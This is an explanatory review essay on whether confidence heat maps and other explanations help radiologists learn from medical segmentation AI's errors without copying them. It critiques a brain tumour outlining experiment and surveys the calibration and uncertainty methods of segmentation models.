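# Whether explanations help clinicians learn from medical AI's mistakes without copying them

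## What it means to learn from a system's error

A decision support system is software that advises a clinician on a case while the clinician keeps the final decision. Radiology departments use many such systems, which often give their advice as a mark on an image. Suppose a trainee radiologist opens an MRI scan of a patient with a brain tumour and sees a coloured area over the tissue the system classifies as tumour. The area is too large because it includes some of the swelling (oedema) around the tumour. This swelling occurs because brain tumours often make nearby tissue take up water. On MRI sequences that are sensitive to water, it appears as a bright region that is sometimes far bigger than the tumour and can hide the tumour's edge.

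Some weeks later, the trainee outlines the tumour on a similar scan without the system. The trainee may draw it too wide, as the system did, or may outline it as well or as badly as before the episode. A trainee who worked out at the time why the coloured area was wrong may separate tumour from swelling better than before.

Developers often attach explanations to a system's output, such as a display of its confidence about each part of an image. The question is whether these explanations make clinicians less likely to repeat the system's errors and more likely to improve. An experiment in which radiologists outlined brain tumours had encouraging results, but how much it proves depends on what counts as learning. The question matters because hospitals rely on clinicians' own judgement to catch the system's mistakes, which clinicians can't do if they have learned to make the same ones.

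### Why scores with the system switched on are not enough

We can't distinguish the three results by measuring how accurate trainees are while they use the system. When the system's outline is right, even a trainee who has learned nothing can score well by accepting it. When the outline is wrong, a trainee who rejects it may have recognised the swelling or may just distrust software, and a trainee who accepts it may know better but be in a hurry.

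Psychologists distinguished learning from performance long before medical AI. Soderstrom and Bjork (2015), in *Learning Versus Performance*, define learning as relatively permanent changes that support later retention and use in new settings. Performance is what one can observe during practice or just after it, and it fluctuates for many reasons. Learning can occur without any visible improvement in performance. In a 1930 experiment, rats explored a maze for ten days with no food at the end and made as many errors as rats that never received food. When the experimenters introduced food on day 11, the errors quickly dropped to the level of rats that had received it from the start, which showed that the rats had already learned the maze. Learners can also perform well during practice and learn little. Soderstrom and Bjork report that the conditions that produce the most errors during practice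 often produce the most learning.

Experiments with AI assistance show the same gap. *Human-AI Conversational Behaviors Predict Unassisted Task Performance* (2026) describes a game scored by how many of 64 discs a player holds. Players with an AI assistant finished with 27.3 discs on average, against 21.5 for players without one. In later rounds without the assistant, the advantage shrank to a quarter of a disc, too small to distinguish from zero. Players who scored higher with the assistant tended to score somewhat lower without it (a correlation of about −0.31).

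Bastani and colleagues gave about 1,000 high-school students either unrestricted access to GPT-4 during mathematics practice or no access. In the results summarised in *Faster Completion, Less Learning* (2026), the students with access did 48% better while they had it, but 17% worse than the control group on a later exam without it. The practice scores alone would have been misleading about which group was learning more.

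The logic-puzzle experiment in *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (Wu, Belem and colleagues, 2026) is useful because its simulated assistant was always correct, so nobody could have picked up a false belief from it. Wu and colleagues used each person's score in the phase where help was available to predict their later unaided score. People who had asked for help did worse than predicted, while those who hadn't did better. This may partly reflect differences between people who choose to ask for help and people who don't. The randomised comparison is safer in that respect, and it gives weaker evidence of the same pattern. Between the first test and the last, people with easy access to help improved by 1.32 correct placements a minute, compared with 1.95 for people with no access. That difference is statistically significant only at a lenient threshold.

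The recent experiments show that people's scores with assistance are a poor guide to their scores without it, but they do not prove that assistance harms learning. *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* (Trattner, 2026) reviews these experiments, including one on a decision-making task in which people did better while they had the assistant but afterwards showed neither lost skill nor learning. A version of the mathematics tutor that guided students instead of answering for them also largely removed the harm.

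Medical studies can separate what readers learn from what AI advice adds if they report accuracy with and without the advice. In *Improving the diagnostic performance of inexperienced readers for thyroid nodules*, 26 readers judged ultrasound cases with 68.0% accuracy before training and 71.2% after studying 3,000 cases by themselves. With AI advice, they reached 75.8%. Of the total rise of 7.8 points, the readers could keep 3.2 without the software, while the other 4.6 depended on it.

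### Tests that can show learning

Trattner works on fact-checking, which has the same problem. A tool helps people judge the claim in front of them, but nobody knows how they will judge later ones. The proposed protocol sets three requirements for the later test, all of which also apply to tests involving tumours.

To show that someone has learned from a system's error, a test has to meet three conditions. First, the person has to work without the system or any equivalent AI help, because otherwise compliance could be mistaken for learning. This is the unaided test. Second, the cases have to be new, because a trainee who redraws a scan seen half an hour earlier may remember that scan and have learned nothing about tumours in general. Researchers call success on new cases "transfer". Third, some time has to pass after practice, because an effect present five minutes later may be gone by the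 following week. Success after a delay is called "retention".

Few studies meet every condition. *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* reports a randomised experiment from 2026 in which 354 people solved fraction problems. One group had GPT-5 in a sidebar for the first twelve problems and then lost it for the last few, on which they did worse than people who had worked alone throughout. The test was unaided and the problems were new, but it came straight after the practice, so it can't show a lasting loss. A trial in dental education did include a delay, though a short one. *Artificial intelligence-assisted training for proximal caries diagnosis by undergraduate dental students* describes 82 students who trained for an hour, with or without AI, to judge tooth decay on X-rays, and then took a test without AI one day later.

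Trattner adds a point that is easy to miss. A later score means little until one says what it is compared with. In simplified form:

effect of practising with AI = average later unaided score after AI practice − average later unaided score after some other activity

If the comparison is ordinary practice without AI, a negative result shows that practice with AI taught people less. Both groups may still have improved, so a claim that trainees lost ability also needs a comparable score from before they used the system.

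### Scoring an outline

Segmentation means marking which pixels of an image belong to a structure such as a tumour. Researchers score the resulting outline against a reference standard, which is an outline that experts have approved. Because an outline can be a little better or a little worse, its score can show small amounts of learning, whereas many medical judgements, such as whether a patient has a fracture, are either right or wrong.

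The usual score is intersection over union, or IoU. *Metric Hub* (2026), a catalogue of measures for medical data, defines it for two areas A and B as

IoU = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|

that is, the area the outlines share, divided by the area they cover together. It runs from 0 for no overlap to 1 for identical outlines.

Suppose a tumour covers 100 pixels, and a trainee draws an outline of 120 pixels, of which 80 lie on the tumour. The trainee has missed 20 pixels of tumour and included 40 pixels of something else. The two areas together cover 100 + 120 − 80 = 140 pixels, because the shared 80 count only once, so the IoU is 80/140, or 0.57. Later the trainee draws an outline of 100 pixels that shares 90 with the tumour. The combined area is now 110 pixels and the IoU is 90/110, or 0.82, a gain of 0.25. A trainee whose IoU fell from 0.82 to 0.57 would have lost the same amount.

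(Some studies report the Dice score instead, which is twice the shared area divided by the sum of the two areas. It gives 0.73 and 0.90 for the same outlines. Dice scores look more flattering than IoU scores, and one shouldn't compare them directly.)

*Understanding metric-related pitfalls in image analysis validation* (2023) points out that IoU takes no account of shape or boundary. IoU also drops further for the same number of missed pixels when the structure is small. Missing five pixels of a 100-pixel tumour gives a score of 0.95, while missing five of a 10-pixel tumour gives 0.50. The more serious problem here is that IoU does not distinguish between kinds of mistake. Suppose one trainee outlines the whole 100-pixel tumour plus 40 pixels of swelling, and another outlines 71 pixels, all inside the tumour. Both score 0.71, but only the first has made the system's mistake of including the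 swelling. Checking whether someone has copied an error therefore requires looking at where the outline is wrong as well as by how much.

### Certainty as part of knowledge

Tests normally treat a right answer as knowledge and a wrong one as a lack of it. Hunt (2003), in *The concept of knowledge and how to measure it*, argues that this misses how sure the person is, and proposes asking "How sure are you?" after every answer and scoring correctness and confidence together.

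Two trainees could both draw the outline that scores 0.57. One doubts the edge near the swelling and asks a senior colleague to check it. The other is certain, signs off the scan and draws the next one the same way. Their accuracy scores are the same, but in Hunt's view the certain trainee is worse off, because people act on beliefs they are sure of, and a confident false belief will keep producing errors that nobody thinks to question. Conversely, a trainee who draws the tumour correctly but without confidence may accept a worse outline as soon as a system suggests one.

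Hunt's approach records certainty in degrees, so it doesn't need a threshold at which a belief becomes knowledge that a person can use, and there is no obvious place to set one. A rise in confidence is good when accuracy also rises but bad when accuracy falls, and a drop in confidence may be healthy in someone who had been too sure. Adding the changes in confidence and accuracy into a single learning score would hide these differences.

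### Four ways of going wrong

People who write about AI in medicine often run several different harms together. They occur at different times, and they need different tests.

Over-reliance is accepting a system's advice when it is wrong. Researchers also call it automation bias when the system is automated. *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* gives an example from brain scans on which the AI had wrongly marked an aneurysm, a bulge in a blood vessel. Inexperienced readers rated 19 of 30 readings as unremarkable without the AI, but only 7 of 30 with the false marks in view. Very experienced readers gave that rating in 19 of 30 readings either way. Greengrass (2026), in *Rethinking AI in clinical decision support*, notes a less obvious form of over-reliance, in which a clinician misses a problem because no alert appeared. Both forms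 occur while the system is on, and the aneurysm figures don't show what the same readers would do once it is off.

False learning means becoming worse at a task when working alone because of exposure to a system's wrong output. The trainee who fell from 0.82 to 0.57 after using a bad system is an example. A similar concept in the medical literature is "mis-skilling", which *Preserving clinical skills in the age of AI assistance* (Berzin and Topol, 2025) describes as adopting errors or bias from AI.

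Bias inheritance is narrower than false learning. It means repeating the system's own systematic error after the system has been switched off. In *Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases*, Vicente and Matute (2023) found that people who had worked with a biased AI on a simulated diagnosis task went on to make the same errors without it. A trainee who now always includes the swelling in outlines, as the system did, has inherited its bias. A trainee whom the system left confused, and who now draws outlines that are sometimes too wide and sometimes too narrow, has learned something false but hasn't inherited a bias, because the errors don't follow the system's pattern.

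Deskilling is the loss of a skill through lack of practice while a system does the work, and it can happen even if the system is never wrong. The standard example is pilots in automated cockpits, who lose some of their ability to navigate and recall procedures. Researchers have raised the same worry about doctors who perform colonoscopies with AI. Trainees risk never developing the skill at all, which Greengrass calls never-skilling.

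An explanation that reveals an output is wrong could plausibly protect clinicians against over-reliance, and through that against false learning and bias inheritance. It is harder to see how it would protect against deskilling, which happens because clinicians stop doing the work themselves and may occur even when the system's outputs are correct.

### Why an explanation might help, and why it might not

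The hope that explanations will help people learn comes from research on education. An explanation supplies background and reasons that a bare answer lacks, which let learners connect new information to what they already know and recognise when it applies again. The psychologists Ann Brown and Mary Jo Kane reported in 1988 that learners were better able to apply a new problem-solving strategy to other problems when the demonstration included an explanation.

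A teacher standing next to the trainee would explain the swelling by saying that water is bright on this type of scan, so brightness alone doesn't mean tumour. The teacher would then have the trainee check which part lights up on the scan taken after the contrast agent and draw the edge accordingly. This explanation builds on the trainee's existing knowledge of some anatomy and MRI physics, and it provides a rule to use on the next patient.

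AI explanations usually describe either how a system works in general or one particular output. The second kind, called local explanations, might show which pixels the system is unsure of. A common form is the confidence heat map, a coloured overlay that shows how sure the system is about each part of the image. Over the swelling, it might show a colour that stands for doubt. That colour gives statistical information about the model's output, but nothing about water, contrast agents or why the edge is hard to see.

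Greengrass argues that a clinically useful explanation should help clinicians tell the alternatives apart, show which evidence supports or weakens each, and show what information is missing. A heat map does little of this. Greengrass also warns that a system's explanation may not reflect the computation behind its answer, which leaves the clinician with two outputs to check. Greengrass adds that a display of confidence may reassure people when it should make them look again.

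Still, a heat map may help a trainee learn from an error by showing where to look. A trainee who knows about oedema and sees doubt spread over the bright rim may ask what is odd about that region and work out the missing reason. Given what Soderstrom and Bjork report about effortful practice, the trainee might even remember that reason longer than one supplied by the system. But this only works if the doubt falls on the part that is actually wrong and the trainee knows enough to interpret it. If the system is confident in its mistake, the map will colour the swelling as certain tumour and support the error.

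## The brain tumour segmentation experiment

*Promoting Learning Through Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (Ellenrieder, Kallina and colleagues, 2023) describes an experiment in which radiologists in German hospitals outlined brain tumours with good or bad AI support, with or without an explanation. The team compared how well the radiologists outlined a scan alone before and after using the support. Radiologists who had bad support became much worse without an explanation, but slightly better with one. The team had expected an explanation only to reduce the loss.

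The paper won the best paper award at the main information systems conference, ahead of more than 1,300 other publications, according to TU Darmstadt's *Evaluating Brain Tumours with Artificial Intelligence* (2023). Its lead author now publishes as Sara Jourdan, and the full text is also a chapter of Jourdan's doctoral dissertation, *From Assistance to Empowerment* (2024).

### How the experiment worked

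The researchers wanted a task on which people could get a little better or a little worse. Two experienced radiologists suggested outlining tumours surrounded by swelling, which novices find especially hard. The scans showed gliomas, a common type of brain tumour, and came from the BraTS 2020 collection. Its outlines, approved by experienced neuroradiologists, served as the reference standard. Fast-growing (high-grade) tumours were shown on a water-sensitive sequence, and slower-growing (low-grade) ones on scans taken after a contrast agent. A good outline contained the core of the tumour and none of the swelling.

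Forty-two people from radiology departments took part between December 2022 and March 2023. Eighteen had less than a year of clinical experience, 16 had one to three years, and eight had more. The researchers mainly recruited novices because they make more errors and so have more to gain from support.

Each participant completed three rounds, and each round had five steps:

1. Outline a reference scan alone.
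2. Outline a similar scan with AI support.
3. Outline a second similar scan with AI support.
4. Outline a third similar scan with AI support.
5. Outline the reference scan from step 1 again, alone.

A round took 6 minutes and 43 seconds on average. Two rounds used high-grade tumours and one used low-grade tumours, and every participant saw the same scans. Participants could scroll through the whole brain but drew on a single slice that the researchers had chosen. The support appeared as a see-through overlay that they could switch on and off.

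The researchers created four kinds of support by varying its accuracy and its explanation. Good support was right for more than 90% of the tumour area, slightly better than usual clinical practice. Bad support was right for less than 50%, missing large parts of the tumour and marking large areas of healthy tissue as tumour.

Unexplained support showed the supposed tumour in one colour. Explained support showed a confidence heat map that was red where the system was confident of tumour, green where it was confident of healthy tissue, and yellow where it was unsure. A number above the scan gave the system's average confidence across the pixels it counted as tumour. The researchers randomly assigned each participant to one of the four kinds of support for the whole experiment, so participants with bad support saw only bad outlines, nine in all.

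The heat map followed a design guide from *Bringing Machine Learning Systems into Clinical Practice* (Pumplun, Peters and colleagues, 2023), a paper by a team that shared members with this one. They had developed the guide with a prototype for classifying lung nodules and tested it on 45 radiologists, who found the system with explanations easier to understand and less effort to use than one without. These findings concern users' perceptions, so it was still unknown whether the design also helps people learn.

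Ellenrieder and colleagues measured learning as the change in IoU (the overlap score from 0 to 1) between the first and last outline of the reference scan, and as the change in how sure participants were of their outline, on a five-point scale from "not sure at all" to "extremely sure". They took the confidence measure from Hunt and gave both measures equal weight. They also recorded participants thinking aloud and interviewed them afterwards.

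### What changed

| Support | Participants | Mean change in IoU | Mean change in confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good, unexplained | 11 | +0.14 | +0.61 |
| Good, explained | 10 | +0.27 | +1.30 |
| Bad, unexplained | 10 | −0.22 | −1.10 |
| Bad, explained | 11 | +0.08 | +0.27 |

These changes are large for seven minutes of work. The trainee in the earlier worked example gained 0.25. Participants with good, explained support gained slightly more than that on average, and those with bad, unexplained support lost nearly as much.

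The explanation added 0.13 to the gain in IoU when the support was good (95% interval 0.04 to 0.22) and made a difference of 0.31 when it was bad (0.22 to 0.39). Explanations therefore seem to have mattered more when the system was wrong, but the researchers compared the four groups pair by pair and did not directly test whether the effect of explanations depended on the system's accuracy. The pattern for confidence was similar, with differences of 0.69 points for good support and 1.37 for bad.

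The paper also finds no significant difference between bad, explained support and good, unexplained support. It concludes that the two have the same learning outcome, but this doesn't follow. The interval for the difference runs from 0.03 in favour of the bad, explained support to 0.14 in favour of the good, unexplained support. A difference of 0.14 is as large as the entire gain from good, unexplained support, so the data are compatible with bad, explained support being substantially worse.

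Participants who rated themselves as having little experience with brain tumours changed their confidence more than the others, by 1.06 points against 0.73. Their IoU also changed slightly more (0.20 against 0.16), although that difference was not significant. The researchers interpret this as learning declining slightly with experience. But they ignored the direction of each change when they calculated these averages, so a loss of 0.20 counts the same as a gain of 0.20. The more experienced participants may have learned less from good support, been harmed less by bad support, or both.

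The recordings give some idea of how the heat map could have helped. One radiologist with brain tumour experience, who received bad, explained support, had trouble seeing the tumour's edge in the blur of the swelling. The radiologist noticed that the heat map also showed uncertainty there, with large areas in yellow, especially around the core. Since swelling isn't part of the tumour, the radiologist thought the AI's uncertainty made sense and decided to draw the boundary there, "even if it was not classified as green".

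That is close to the best case for heat maps, but this radiologist already knew the medical reason for the doubt, and a first-year intern might not have. Another participant, who had good AI support with explanations, said it refreshed knowledge that had become blurred over the years. That is valuable, but it differs from learning something new.

### What a repeated scan can show

The design has two strengths. First, participants drew the scored outlines without help. Second, the AI never marked the reference scan, so participants had no AI outline of it to reproduce from memory. To do better on the last outline, they had to apply something from the three scans in between.

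However, participants had already outlined the reference scan once, a few minutes earlier. A participant who realised during the second scan that their first outline had been too wide could go back and fix that mistake. The experiment therefore doesn't test whether learning transfers to new scans or lasts over time.

The averages give some reason to doubt that the changes lasted even from one round to the next. Participants with good, explained support gained 1.30 points of confidence per round. If they had kept all of it, they would have gained 3.9 points over three rounds on a scale where the largest possible rise is 4. On average, they would have had to go from almost "not sure at all" to "extremely sure". Their IoU would have risen by 0.81, which is possible only if their first outlines scored 0.19 or less. Lasting losses in the group with bad, unexplained support seem just as unlikely,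 because they would have totalled 0.66 in IoU and 3.3 points of confidence.

More plausibly, participants started each round with much of the change gone. We would expect some of this even if they had learned a lot, because the scans differed and one round used another type of tumour. Still, at least part of each gain or loss was probably specific to the scan they were outlining. The researchers could have checked this with data they already had, by comparing the groups' first outlines in the second and third rounds, which participants drew alone on a new scan. That would have tested them on new cases, though only minutes later. The paper reports only changes within rounds, not starting scores.

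There was also no group that practised without AI. People may improve simply because they have drawn several similar tumours in a row, or get worse because they are tired. If p is the change that practice alone would have produced, the effect of bad, explained support compared with ordinary practice is

0.08 − p

This support helped if practice alone would have raised IoU by 0.03, but participants would have done better without the AI if practice would have raised it by 0.15. The same unknown practice effect applies to the other three groups. The claim that radiologists learned from the system's errors depends on the size of this effect, but the advantage of explained over unexplained support doesn't, because the effect cancels out when groups are compared.

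Practice can improve outlining a great deal. In *Manual prostate MRI segmentation by readers with different experience* (Langkilde, Masaba and colleagues, 2024), medical students and radiology residents outlined the prostate without AI. After each round, an expert spent half an hour with each reader reviewing systematic errors. The share of the students' outlines counted as accurate rose from 47.5% in the first round to 68.3% in the second and 84.0% in the third. One student went from two accurate outlines out of ten to 90 out of 90. The other three students showed no statistically reliable improvement, and the residents were accurate throughout.

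Those students segmented far more scans than the radiologists in the tumour experiment, and they had a teacher, so we can't use their gains to estimate p. Their results show how much p depends on the person and the task, which makes it hard to guess what the 42 radiologists would have done without AI.

Small changes such as 0.08 are also hard to interpret because experts don't agree on where brain tumours end. *A systematic review of machine learning approaches for MRI-based brain tumor analysis* gives typical Dice scores of 0.74 to 0.85 between experts outlining a whole tumour, equivalent to IoU scores of about 0.59 to 0.74. Agreement is considerably lower for ambiguous parts such as the core that doesn't take up contrast agent, which was part of the area participants had to outline in the high-grade cases. In *Expertise Affects Inter-Observer Agreement at Peripheral Locations within a Brain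 Tumor* (Crowe, Alderson and colleagues, 2017), eight radiologists and 12 students outlined tumours, and agreement was low in both groups and lowest on the slices towards the tumour's ends.

This kind of disagreement couldn't easily produce a loss of 0.22 in one randomly assigned group and a gain in the other three. But a rise of 0.08 may partly mean that participants came to draw more like the particular experts who annotated the BraTS scans. The experiment also used only three reference scans, and the paper doesn't report results for each one, so we can't tell how much the results varied between tumours.

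### Where the heat map showed doubt

The paper never states whether the heat map showed doubt in the places where the bad support was wrong, which is the most important fact about the explanation. Bad support was wrong about more than half of the tumour area. The paper describes the accuracy of the outlines and the meaning of the colours separately. It doesn't say how the researchers decided which pixels of a bad outline to colour red, yellow or green, and it names no segmentation model that could have produced the confidence values.

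Suppose the explanations coloured the correctly marked tumour red and most of the wrongly marked tissue yellow. A radiologist could then get a much better outline by keeping the red area and discarding the yellow. The explained support would have contained much of the right answer, which the unexplained support lacked. It would be unsurprising that people learned more from it, and somewhat misleading to call the support "bad".

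If instead the yellow lay along the whole edge of the marked area, whether or not the edge was right, the map would have been a general reminder that the boundary was difficult. If much of the wrongly marked tissue was red, participants improved even though the map showed the errors as confident predictions. That would be the most impressive of the three results, because it would mean participants recognised that the explanation was misleading.

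The only evidence on this point is the remark from the radiologist who talked about yellow areas in the swelling. In that case, the uncertainty was in tissue that the radiologist thought the system had got wrong. One remark can't establish how the maps looked in general, but it fits the first possibility better than the third.

If the average confidence figure was low for bad support, participants may have inferred that the system was having trouble with the whole scan and paid less attention to its outline. Anyone who ignored the outline was practising alone, so the gain of 0.08 might have come from ordinary practice. However, all participants said in the interviews that they had taken the AI's advice into account. The experiment can't separate the effect of the heat map from the effect of the confidence figure, because everyone with explained support had both.

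The experiment supports a narrower claim than the paper's title makes. Radiologists did better with bad AI support when they also saw signs of its uncertainty, and those signs probably appeared in useful places. The experiment doesn't show what happens when a system is wrong but signals little uncertainty.

### False belief or confusion

The paper's evidence for false learning comes from the group given bad support without explanations. Their outlines became worse by 0.22 after only a few minutes with the system. If the effect lasts, this result should worry hospitals most.

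The same participants also became less confident in their outlines, by more than a point. Ellenrieder and colleagues count this, along with the fall in IoU, as a sign of false learning. But Hunt worries more about people who are wrong and certain, so by that account it is better that the participants' confidence fell along with their accuracy.

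## Whether real segmentation systems can show where they are wrong

Ellenrieder and colleagues constructed the heat maps for their experiment, and probably marked uncertainty where it was useful. A hospital would have to rely on a working model's confidence values, which may be high even where the model is wrong.

### How a model arrives at a confidence value

A segmentation model takes one or more scans of the same brain and computes a number, z, for every pixel. The more the image around the pixel resembles tumours in the training data, the higher z is. It can be any positive or negative number, so the model converts it to a value between 0 and 1:

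p = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

A pixel's score z of 0 becomes a probability p of 0.50, a score of 2 becomes 0.88 and a score of 4 becomes 0.98. The model usually marks every pixel with p above 0.5 as tumour. A plain overlay shows only which pixels were marked, whereas a heat map shows p itself.

It is tempting to read a p of 0.7 as a 70% chance of tumour, but nothing in the formula guarantees this. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) describes a well-calibrated model as one whose confidence reflects the true likelihood of being correct. Among all pixels with a p of about 0.7, about 70% should be tumour. To check this, researchers sort pixels into bins by confidence and compare the average confidence in each bin with the share of its pixels that are tumour in the reference standard. The expected calibration error (ECE) is the average gap, with larger bins counting for more:

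ECE = Σ (pixels in bin / all pixels) × |average confidence in bin − share of tumour in bin|

Suppose two models process the same row of six pixels, running from the tumour's core through the swelling to healthy tissue.

| Pixel | True tissue | Calibrated map | Overconfident map |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Tumour core | 0.98 (red) | 0.99 (red) |
| 2 | Tumour edge | 0.60 (yellow) | 0.98 (red) |
| 3 | Tumour edge | 0.55 (yellow) | 0.97 (red) |
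| 4 | Swelling | 0.55 (yellow) | 0.97 (red) |
| 5 | Swelling | 0.52 (yellow) | 0.96 (red) |
| 6 | Healthy tissue | 0.02 (green) | 0.01 (green) |

Both models mark pixels 1 to 5 as tumour, so they produce the same wrong outline, with an IoU of 0.60. Half of the four yellow pixels on the calibrated map are tumour. The average confidence for these four pixels is 0.56 on that map and 0.97 on the overconfident one. With one bin for each colour, the ECE is 0.04 for the calibrated map and 0.31 for the overconfident map.

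A trainee would see from the first map that the edge needs checking, and might compare it with the scan taken after the contrast agent. The second map would give them no reason to look again. Even the first map doesn't locate the error, because pixels 3 and 4 have the same colour and only one is wrong, so the trainee still has to know what swelling looks like.

A useful map has to be well calibrated, but it also has to show more doubt where the model is wrong than where it is right. A model that gave all six pixels a confidence of 0.50 would have an ECE of zero, since half of them are tumour, but its map would be yellow everywhere, so nobody could learn from it where the model was wrong.

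### How training produces confident errors

Segmentation models are often overconfident, and Lux, Berger and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond scalar losses*, trace much of this to how developers train them. Training repeatedly adjusts a model to reduce a penalty, called the loss. Many developers base the loss on the Dice score, an overlap measure similar to IoU, because it heavily penalises a model that misses all the tumour, even when the tumour fills very little of the scan. In the brain metastasis scans that Lux and colleagues used, lesions filled an average of 0.17% of the volume, so a model could be right about more than 99% of it without finding any tumour.

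The trouble comes when the model can't tell certain pixels apart. Suppose 100 pixels look the same to it, of which 45 are tumour and 55 are swelling. It has to give them all the same p. Under cross-entropy, a common loss that scores each pixel's probability separately, each tumour pixel pushes p up with a force of 1 − p and each swelling pixel pushes it down with a force of p. The forces balance when

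45 × (1 − p) = 55 × p

which gives p = 0.45, exactly the share of tumour.

The Dice loss multiplies every push, up or down, by p(1 − p). This factor is the same for all 100 pixels, so it can't balance the upward and downward pushes, which stop only when p reaches 0 or 1. p rises whenever the share of tumour is more than half the model's current Dice score. If that score is 0.80, the cutoff is 0.40, and all 100 pixels move towards certain tumour even though most of them are swelling. This is the same mistake as on the trainee's screen, and the heat map would colour it solid red.

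Developers can train models so that their confidence better matches their accuracy. Lux and colleagues changed the training signal so that it grows with the size of the error at each pixel. On brain metastases, the largest gap between confidence and accuracy in any confidence bin fell from 0.41 to 0.14, while the Dice score rose slightly, from 0.70 to 0.71. Barfoot (2025), in *Average Calibration Losses for Reliable Uncertainty in Medical Image Segmentation*, tested two versions of an added calibration penalty on four datasets. One version improved calibration more but often made the outlines worse, while the other preserved the outlines but improved calibration less.

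A simpler correction, called temperature scaling, divides every z by a constant after training. Dividing by 4 turns a confidence of 0.98 into 0.73. But Lux and colleagues warn that such corrections work less well when new scans differ from those used to choose the constant, which often happens when a model moves to another hospital.

### Repeated predictions with random dropout

A model's confidence comes from a single calculation. Monte Carlo dropout tests how stable that confidence is by switching off random parts of the network, running the scan again and repeating this many times. A pixel whose p stays near 0.9 gets a low uncertainty, while one whose p jumps between 0.2 and 0.9 gets a high one. The method can miss a mistake that most of the network has learned, because the runs will repeat it.

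Wong, Sarikaya and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence is Not Reliability*, tried dropout on scans of 126 glioma patients from a later edition of the BraTS collection. They ran two models 20 times per patient, averaged the results for each pixel and calculated the entropy of that average p:

H = −p log p − (1 − p) log(1 − p)

Entropy is zero when p is 0 or 1 and highest when p is 0.5.

They then measured how often a randomly chosen wrong pixel had higher entropy than a randomly chosen correct one. This measure, called AUROC, is 0.5 for random ranking and 1 for perfect ranking. Both models scored about 0.98, but AUROC depends only on how the pixels rank by entropy. The two maps in the table rank their pixels identically, so both score 0.94, although only one would warn a trainee. The large area of easy background in a real scan also raises the score.

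On the part of the tumour that takes up contrast agent, the weaker of the two models had a misleadingly low average entropy of 0.05, compared with 0.34 for the stronger model. The weaker model's entropy was as low in patients whose outlines of this part were badly wrong as in patients whose outlines were good. In one patient with a badly failed outline, the uncertainty was mostly away from the main error, so a trainee who followed the map would have checked the wrong place.

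Wong and colleagues also report an ECE of 0.915 for this model on the same part of the tumour, which is hard to reconcile with their other results. They found that about 40% of pixels were tumour at almost every level of confidence, so the gap in those bins can't exceed 0.60. The model also reached a Dice score of 0.71, which is too high for a model that is wrong about nearly everything. The entropy values are better evidence that it was overconfident.

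Uncertainty was more useful for choosing which scans to check. When the researchers sorted patients by the stronger model's average entropy, the most uncertain quarter had a median Dice score of 0.835 for the whole tumour, against 0.925 for the least uncertain quarter. This average could help a department decide which outlines a senior radiologist should review, but a trainee couldn't tell from it what is wrong with an outline.

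### Evidential learning and the UCSF meningioma model

A p of 0.5 can mean that the model found little evidence either way or plenty on both sides. Evidential deep learning tries to separate these cases. For each pixel, the network outputs an amount of evidence for tumour and an amount for healthy tissue, which together define a range of plausible probabilities (a Beta distribution). In the usual version, one unit of evidence on each side gives an average of 0.5 with a standard deviation of 0.22, while 99 units on each side give the same average with a standard deviation of 0.04.

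In *Segmenting with confidence through uncertainty quantification for brain tumor imaging* (2026), Guennoun, Nedelec and colleagues applied this method at the University of California, San Francisco, to meningiomas, the most common tumours that start in or around the brain. They trained their models on 1,655 MRI scans from 788 patients and tested them on 68 scans from 43 other patients. The median Dice score was 0.93 on those test scans and 0.92 on 353 patients from Duke University.

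The preprint *Segmenting with Confidence* combined five networks of three designs, because a single evidential network can still be overconfident. The training loss also penalised strong evidence for a wrong answer. The combined output was used to calculate a 95% interval for each tumour's volume. Well-calibrated intervals should contain the true volume in 95% of cases, and these did in 93%. Intervals from five networks of the same design contained it in 87% of cases, and intervals from dropout did in 66% or 72%, depending on how much of the network was switched off.

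That is a good result, though 68 scans are too few to estimate the coverage to within a few points. The preprint reports no coverage for the Duke patients, and its accuracy figure for them comes from the five networks of the same design. We therefore don't know whether the better-calibrated combination would stay calibrated at another hospital.

A bigger limitation for teaching is that a tumour's volume can be right when its outline is wrong. If a model includes two cubic centimetres of swelling and misses two cubic centimetres of tumour, the errors cancel out and the volume interval may look perfect. The evidence about where the maps show uncertainty is mostly visual. Uncertainty was high along tumour borders and where a tumour touched veins or surgical scars that also light up after the contrast agent. These places are also difficult for neuroradiologists, which is encouraging. The intervals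 tended to be wider for cases that a neuroradiologist had rated as difficult, but the difference wasn't statistically significant.

No clinicians used the maps to make decisions. Neuroradiologists corrected the reference outlines and rated case difficulty, but Guennoun and colleagues state that the effect on clinical decisions was beyond the scope of their work. In a UCSF article, Krigel's *Can Uncertainty Scores Help Experts Trust AI Brain Tumor Analysis?*, the senior researcher Andreas Rauschecker says future studies should compare the model's uncertainty with disagreement among several human annotators. The study shows that a real model can produce much better uncertainty estimates than dropout does, but it didn't test whether anyone would learn from them.

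### Warning signs inside the model

A model's intermediate calculations may contain signs of failure that its final confidence values lack. In *Medical AI Encodes a "Feeling of Error"*, Ma, Peng and colleagues (2026) looked for such signs in MedSAM, a general-purpose medical segmentation model they had adapted to cancer scans.

Ma and colleagues recorded the activity in six layers of the network and trained a sparse autoencoder on each. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that re-describes this activity using a few patterns at a time, here about eight from a dictionary of 1,536, which the researchers call concepts. Some concepts matched anatomical structures closely enough to get a clinical label such as "tumour" or "peripheral zone" (part of the prostate), and two radiologists agreed with all the labels they saw. The researchers then trained a classifier to predict from the active concepts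 whether an outline had failed, meaning its Dice score was below a set threshold.

In failed outlines, fewer patterns were active and their activity was weaker, a large difference of about 1.8 standard deviations. In one failed case, the model had drawn a tumour although its tumour pattern was barely active. The classifier also worked on a collection of prostate scans it had never seen, with an AUROC of 0.74. Methods based on the model's output did no better than guessing on those scans, with AUROCs between 0.48 and 0.53.

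The researchers also tested what happens when software deletes the parts of an outline that these warnings flag. They measured detection with the F1 score, which is high only if the method catches most failures and most of its warnings are correct. With output-level warnings, raising F1 by about 20 points lowered Dice by 8 to 10 points. More sensitive warnings catch more failures but also flag acceptable areas, and deleting those areas makes the outline worse.

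In one comparison on prostate scans, researchers reran the model on flipped and brightened copies of each image and treated disagreement between the runs as a warning. This raised the F1 score from 0.36 to 0.59 but lowered the Dice score from 0.51 to 0.43. The method based on internal patterns reached an F1 score of 0.64 with almost no loss in Dice score, at 0.50. These Dice scores are low, though, and the method might help less with a model that makes fewer and subtler mistakes. It also only deletes areas, so it can't restore tumour that the model has missed.

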